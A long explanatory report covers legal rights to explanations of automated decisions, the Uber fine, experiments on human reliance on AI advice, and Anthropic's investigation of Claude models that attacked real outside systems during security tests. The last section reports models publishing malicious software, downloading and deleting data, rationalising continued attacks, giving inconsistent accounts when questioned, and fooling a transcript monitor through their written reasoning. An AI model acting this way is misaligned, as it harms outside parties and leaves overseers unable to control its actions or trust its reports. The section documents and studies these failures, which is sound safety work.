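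The judgment also requires the explanation to let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

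"Actually applied" is the more demanding part because it effectively makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A fluent explanation would fail this requirement if it didn't match the calculation.

#### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal their formula, but the court ruled that they can't decide this for themselves. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much she can see.

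The objection is stronger when a lender releases more explanations. One letter to Ana, with her own data and one change that would have got her the loan, tells a competitor almost nothing. Thousands of detailed explanations could reveal far more, since Selbæk and Hammer could rebuild much of a model from its SHAP explanations. A lender therefore has some reason to resist publishing its explanations in bulk, but very little reason to refuse an explanation to one applicant.

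#### Article 86

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is on the high-risk list, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, not the one that built it, must provide the explanation.

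This right also covers decisions that a person made with a system's help. It applies to a decision taken "on the basis of" the system's output, although an introductory passage of the Act refers to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read it to include any use that by its nature can substantially influence the result. They admit that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only for people whom the GDPR doesn't entitle to an explanation. The person most likely to benefit is someone whose caseworker considered a score along with other evidence and then made her own decision.

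### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a machine or a loan officer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and saying that she failed to reach the passing score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

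Ana's notice could list her debts and missed payment as the reasons, but it would not have to include how many more points she needed. She would also have no right under this law to have a person reconsider the decision. But every refused applicant gets a notice, while in Europe often only those who know to ask get an explanation of an individual decision.

### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers and 290 million for sending their data outside the EU. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority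 fined Uber a further 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers' accounts.

The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes how Uber's systems suspended drivers they had linked to fraud, for example because of detours that seemed to inflate the fare. The regulator also found that Uber temporarily suspended drivers with low customer ratings and that software sometimes removed them permanently. The regulator said that no human took part in these decisions and that drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. According to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the regulator also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about the automation.

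Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters it had never automated permanent removals, fraud suspensions were usually brief, and it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it ended the fraud procedure in 2021 and removals based on ratings in 2022.

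The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, not from the number of drivers. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary from November, puts the fine at almost 2 per cent of worldwide turnover in 2025 and confirms that Uber has appealed, so the findings are not final. Appeals often reduce fines of this size.

Better explanation tools would not have helped Uber much. A driver suspended for a low rating could understand why he lost his account without Shapley values. He needed a warning and someone who could ask whether a suspicious detour was due to a closed road. Article 22 would have applied even if every suspension had been deserved, because the right it grants doesn't depend on whether the software was correct.

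Having an employee approve decisions without properly reviewing them would not solve the problem either. The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. The National Law Review adds that a reviewer needs enough information and the power to depart from the system's recommendation.

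The case supports the view that legal rights give people leverage. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work, and those requests led to the Dutch investigation. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and Uber says it had stopped the practice long before then. The fine doesn't repay any driver's lost income, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to recover it.

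### The rules in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Article 27 is among the postponed provisions.

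Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. It is doubtful that anyone can use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore argue that Article 86 won't cover its present scoring system as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

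The United Kingdom has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can rely on its own legitimate interests to justify many of these decisions, which EU law doesn't allow. It must still inform people and let them contest the decision and get a human review. Mills & Reeve point out that Uber's procedure would not necessarily have been legal under these rules. The UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the rules in March 2026, titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

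From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially helps to make, and which kinds of personal information the program uses. Someone refused a loan will be able to find out that the lender uses such a program, but the rule doesn't entitle her to the reasons for her refusal.

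Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for impact assessments, reasons for adverse decisions, and appeals with human review where feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and debate over replacing it continued, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a company's current duties.

### Which techniques satisfy which duties

None of these laws prescribes a particular explanation method. The table matches the main duties with techniques that could help to meet them.

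| Duty | Technique that could help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| US notice of principal reasons | Readable formula, or Shapley values against an applicant near the pass mark | A short list can omit joint effects |
| EU explanation of the rules actually applied | Readable formula with the person's own figures, plus a counterfactual | One counterfactual reveals little of the overall rule |
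| Article 86 explanation of the AI system's role | Logs of what the official saw, and decisions made with and without the output | An average influence doesn't settle one case |
| Human review | The original file and evidence from outside the model | The reviewer needs time and the power to disagree |
| Canadian duty to monitor outcomes | Control charts by group and random checks | Outcomes can arrive late |
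| Assessment before launch | Tests on past cases and trials without consequences | Live use can differ from the trial |

A letter of a few sentences to Ana would meet much of the European standard. The lender could write that it used her income of 35,000, her debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment, and that she scored 45 but needed 60. It could add that she would have got the loan with the same income and a debt ratio of 30. It should also explain how to correct a mistake in those facts and whom to ask for a review. A regulator could check every statement in the letter by running the formula.

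A lender with an opaque model could still write the sentence about the debt ratio after rerunning the model to check it. Attributions are harder to defend as the rules "actually applied" because they depend on the method and the baseline. A lender that uses them should at least record both choices in its impact assessment before launch.

The refund agent is the hardest to fit into these rules. A refused refund may often be too minor to count as a significant effect, but the National Law Review lists refusals of returns among the automated decisions companies should check. If Article 22 did apply, the agent's letter would be poor evidence of the rules it used, and even rerunning the agent would show only how it tends to decide.

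For decisions with serious consequences, an operator can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to collect the facts, such as the delivery date and the number of earlier returns, and leaving the decision to a short written rule. The shop can then state exactly which rule it applied, and the customer can dispute any fact the model got wrong.

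## How people use explanations and warnings

Review by a loan officer protects Ana only if the officer can tell when her score is wrong. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends adds nothing, and one who overrules it at random makes the decisions worse. The lender needs appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

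### Measuring reliance

For a yes-or-no decision, a person's accuracy with a system's help is

accuracy = q × F + (1 − q) × O

Here q is the share of cases in which the system is right, F is the share of right advice that the person follows, and O is the share of wrong advice that the person overrules. Suppose a lender's system is right in 80 per cent of cases. A loan officer who always follows it is also right 80 per cent of the time. An officer who follows 90 per cent of the right advice and overrules half of the wrong advice is right 82 per cent of the time. A third officer overrules the most wrong advice, 70 per cent, but has the lowest accuracy, also 70 per cent, because she follows only 70 per cent of the right advice.

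Trust doesn't appear in the formula, because people can trust a system whether or not it deserves it. Reported trust also predicts behaviour only weakly. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. A study that reports only higher trust therefore can't show whether people followed more right advice, more wrong advice or both.

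### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help people make better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The first had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight, with the formula either visible or hidden. The models made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

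People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were more confident in the model, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did, which again shows that stated confidence reveals little about behaviour. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

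The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, perhaps because the figures on the screen distracted them from the odd layout. Readable models can still help an auditor, who has time to study the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to work out which apartments it would price badly. But a busy loan officer may not benefit from seeing it.

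Other early studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI was better than the people, who could improve just by deferring to it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which the two were about equal. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw words highlighted by LIME reached 88 per cent.

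No type of explanation did significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence, even when one of the researchers picked the phrases to highlight in the reviews or wrote the explanations for the law questions. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's choice tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Still, 70 per cent of people who saw the hand-picked highlights on the beer reviews found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence.

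Professionals have similar trouble. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Alone, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with image-based explanations. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, whose explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at the optimistic end of the margin of error, explanations recovered only about 7 of the 11.3 points lost.

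A smaller study suggests that explanations add little even when the AI helps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5 per cent, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

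Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, a lender gains most from human review where its officers are already good judges, and an explanation won't make up for a reviewer's lack of skill.

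### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain advice in fluent sentences, which might be easier to use than highlighted words or coefficients. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. All of them saw photographs, technical details and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. Some also saw a written explanation, and some saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the details alone. The researchers picked the cars so that the overall recommendation was right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

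| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points on average, a statistically significant gain. It came from people following correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they got better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Every group would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and in about two thirds of those they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

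The formula above shows how much the benefit depended on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, going from the first row to the last would have raised their accuracy from 55.8 to 56.4 per cent. If the AI had been right less than about 47 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have fallen. An operator who tests explanations only on cases that the system handles well could easily conclude that they help people understand the system when they only persuade people to agree with it.

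The separate verdicts had a similar effect. People followed the recommendation more often when the verdicts from the photographs and the details agreed, though in this experiment agreement was no evidence that the recommendation was right. They hardly reacted when the verdicts conflicted. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

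A larger body of evidence is more favorable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also differ in other ways. The used-car trial also suggests caution, because explanations can raise accuracy just by making people defer to an AI that is better than they are.

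Doctors sometimes benefit little from a model that performs well on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Explanations might persuade doctors to follow more of a model's good advice, but they could also lead doctors to accept its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

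An explanation can help people even when the AI's answer is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, some people without medical training who had misread a radiology report switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation for the AI's wrong answer. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only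 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers counted 12 readings in which adopting the model's error did harm, which is 0.2 per cent of all readings and a tenth of those in which the model was wrong. The 0.2 per cent figure describes the overall risk under the trial's conditions, but the one-in-ten figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know what would happen if the model got worse, for example after a change in its scanners.

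### Warnings and alert fatigue

Repeated exposure can also have the opposite effect, called alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they start to ignore them, including the justified ones. This is likely with detectors for rare faults, because a large share of their warnings are false alarms. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained about how many there were. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a trial of an alert system can find no benefit because of how the system delivers its alerts, even if the underlying algorithm is useful.

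Managers often track the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss, but they can learn little about fatigue from it alone. Suppose a shop's reviewers get 1,000 alerts a week, of which 50 concern real faults. A perfect team would dismiss the other 950, an override rate of 95 per cent. A tired team that dismissed 950 alerts at random would have the same rate but would act on only two or three of the faults. The shop has to recheck a random sample of the dismissed alerts to tell the two teams apart.

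Ranking the alerts and showing fewer of them can help, but the shorter list will leave out some faults. Suppose 1,000 alerts contain 50 faults, and the top 200 contain 45 of them. If reviewers recognise 40 per cent of the faults when they face all 1,000 alerts, they find 20. With the shorter list, they must recognise more than 44 per cent of the 45 faults to find more than 20. If the lighter load lets them recognise 70 per cent, they find about 31.

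Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a rare, specific warning in their fourth experiment, which had 800 participants. Half of them saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates for these apartments were further from the model's inflated prices than those of participants who didn't see the message, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Among participants who didn't see the message, those who could see the model's formula again corrected the model less than those who couldn't. This difference was no longer significant among participants who saw the message.

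The message named the unusual feature, so people knew what to look at. However, each participant saw only two warnings, and both were justified. A loan officer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may react very differently.

### Designs that have helped

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer is an easy change. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated every price before they were introduced to the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't, so the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the test of the warning, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. A plausible explanation is that people noticed the odd layout before the formula could distract them.

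At Ana's lender, the officer could record a provisional decision before the score appears. This takes time on every application but gives the lender a record of how often the score changed his mind, and in which direction. In medicine, the order may matter less. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone.

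Another approach is to show people evidence they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to say they relied on it more. Sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence, so this doesn't prove that evidence makes people careful. It would still be sensible for the refund agent to show a reviewer the delivery date and the relevant line of the policy. The reviewer can find an error in either without having to judge the agent's argument.

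Making people doubt the AI is not enough to make their decisions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues tried a design that highlighted arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI's uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, because they also had to find the right answer themselves.

Dividing a task between people and AI may help more than any explanation. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work this way showed larger gains over people alone than other experiments did, and also better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. This finding is also exploratory. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

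### When the reader can't overrule the system

Loan officers and doctors can overrule a system, but someone who loses a court case can only accept the decision or appeal. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

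On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

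Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees this as a sign that explanations help people feel fairly treated. That is a benefit, and someone who understands a correct ruling may avoid a hopeless appeal. But appeals also correct mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that the chance to contest a decision matters because it allows errors to be corrected and respects people's dignity. An explanation that calms people without helping them find errors would serve neither purpose well.

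The total number of appeals can't show whether an explanation informs people or merely soothes them. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them mistaken, and people appeal 30 per cent of both the correct and the mistaken ones. That makes 300 appeals, 30 of them against mistakes. A soothing explanation might lower the rate to 20 per cent for everyone, leaving 200 appeals, 20 of them against mistakes. An informative one might lead half of the people with mistaken rulings to appeal, and 15 per cent of the rest, making 185 appeals, 50 of them against mistakes. The total falls by a similar amount in both cases, even though the soothing explanation reduces the number of mistakes that are appealed and the informative one increases it.

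The study's averages don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, and participants only imagined appealing, which takes no effort, so the results fit either outcome. The experiments on reviewers give some reason to worry about explanations that soothe people, since reviewers often accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with an explanation. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, a survey experiment with 717 people, any explanation of a mock version of a Dutch police system made participants trust it more and follow its recommendations more readily.

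British courts already have reason to test whether explanations make people more or less likely to challenge mistaken rulings. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges across HM Courts and Tribunals Service can now use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and deployment is well ahead of independent evidence about its effects on the people the courts serve. A court that introduces explanations could give them to a random half of litigants at first, then have other judges review a sample of rulings from both groups, including those that nobody appealed. It could then compare how often people in each group challenged mistaken rulings.

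## Two investigations that combined the tools

Investigators of a real failure usually need more than one technique, because they have to find the bad decisions among the ordinary ones, work out what caused them and establish whom they affected. Amsterdam attempted all of this in 2023 with its Smart Check welfare score. The city could explain every flag but struggled to measure the effects. Anthropic attempted it in 2026, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. It had a fairly clear record of the damage but struggled to explain the models' behaviour.

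### Four incidents in security tests

AI companies measure how much a model could help a hacker by setting it capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to obtain secret information from a simulated target. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in exercises that one outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, they attacked systems unrelated to the exercise.

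| Model | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then got into a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Got into one outside system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |

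Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The public repository that hosted the software removed it within an hour. Anthropic notified everyone affected. Its assessment lists what the models did to each system but doesn't estimate the harm to the people whose data the models read or deleted.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet during a security test, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. But the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident, from January 2026, among them.

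The next search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that had simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Seven harmful runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts is about one in 1.3 million, so people could not have reviewed everything the first stage flagged. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search, and a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The larger number of transcripts is more reassuring, because the first search had failed by leaving transcripts out.

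### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their chains of thought. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* called for better thinking about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated.

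Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It did not claim that the models had lied, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

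#### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident to a separate instance of the model, without the earlier transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three results, about 1 per cent, to be signs of a real system. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent.

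The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original could stay silent, but silence accounts for only 27 points of the gap. A better defence of Mythos 5 is that its prompt stated there was no internet access, and the separate instances lacked this information. If this made the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new result was three times as likely on the real internet, five independent results would shift the odds to 243 to 99 in favour of the real internet, or about 71 per cent. Mythos 5 received far more than five results. They weren't independent, since a very thorough simulation would produce all of them, but the model never ran systematic tests to find out whether it was in one.

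#### Answers that changed with the question

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the model published the software, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

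The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted this and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7 per cent. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

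#### Changing the transcript

Anthropic tested what would have stopped the attacks by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point. The table shows the share of reruns in which the model still acted against the outside system or continued the attack. The starting points and the definitions of an action differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Without the change | With the change |
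|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next step | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
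| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The technical signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead with the attack just as often. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The outright statement did make the attack less common, although in 22 per cent of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The belief therefore mattered somewhat, but the model's behaviour changed only when it was nearly certain that the target was real.

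The reminders point to another cause, which Anthropic calls momentum. Mythos 5 nearly always obeyed an instruction when the instruction came last, but was much less likely to obey it after only three more turns of its own activity.

#### Evidence from activations

Anthropic's tools for reading activations added less. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), a natural language autoencoder produced descriptions suggesting that the surroundings were real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2 per cent in matched text.

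Both results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. The 19 per cent figure has no comparison like the one for the second tool, and autoencoder descriptions include made-up details. Some descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification, so they might only summarise the text. The case against the July explanation would be nearly as strong without the activation results.

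### Different explanations for the other models

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but the explanation for its behaviour doesn't fit every model. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real website. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 per cent of answers, but when asked who had granted it, it always conceded that nobody had. The reruns are consistent with this account, since proof that the company was real changed almost nothing, while a notice about permission changed a great deal.

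In one transcript, the research model looked more responsible. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and later stopped when it recognised a company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to 10 actions, it backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the transcript was weak evidence that the model could be trusted to stop in time. If each stretch of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the chances were strongly linked, many runs would never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

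The research model was also willing to give up on its exercise, which had become impossible when the original target shut down. When Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the exercise in every rerun within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its own broken exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Anthropic has studied that incident in less depth.

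### A monitor that accepted the model's reasons

Anthropic then checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. One monitor reads transcripts afterwards, looking mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated and the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

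However, removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any case that either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

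Another safeguard, a classifier in the coding tool Claude Code that checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but they react to the description of a hacking exercise, so they would also stop legitimate tests.

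### Replications and the missing root cause

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going beyond the permitted targets. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software, in 82 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Another AI model controlled the surroundings and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

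In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least some of its surroundings were fake, and this time that excuse was true. The newer models may be better behaved or just less inclined to suspect a simulation. Anthropic reports both differences, and also that the newer models did harm less often once they had decided a situation was fake.

In a separate set of tasks, a model could not succeed without trying to get past the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other models in all the replications, but according to its own figures, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of these runs.

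The search for a root cause in the training records was inconclusive. A classifier found mild biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in the process, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded such reasoning. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings in those tasks were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suspects that such training inclines models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

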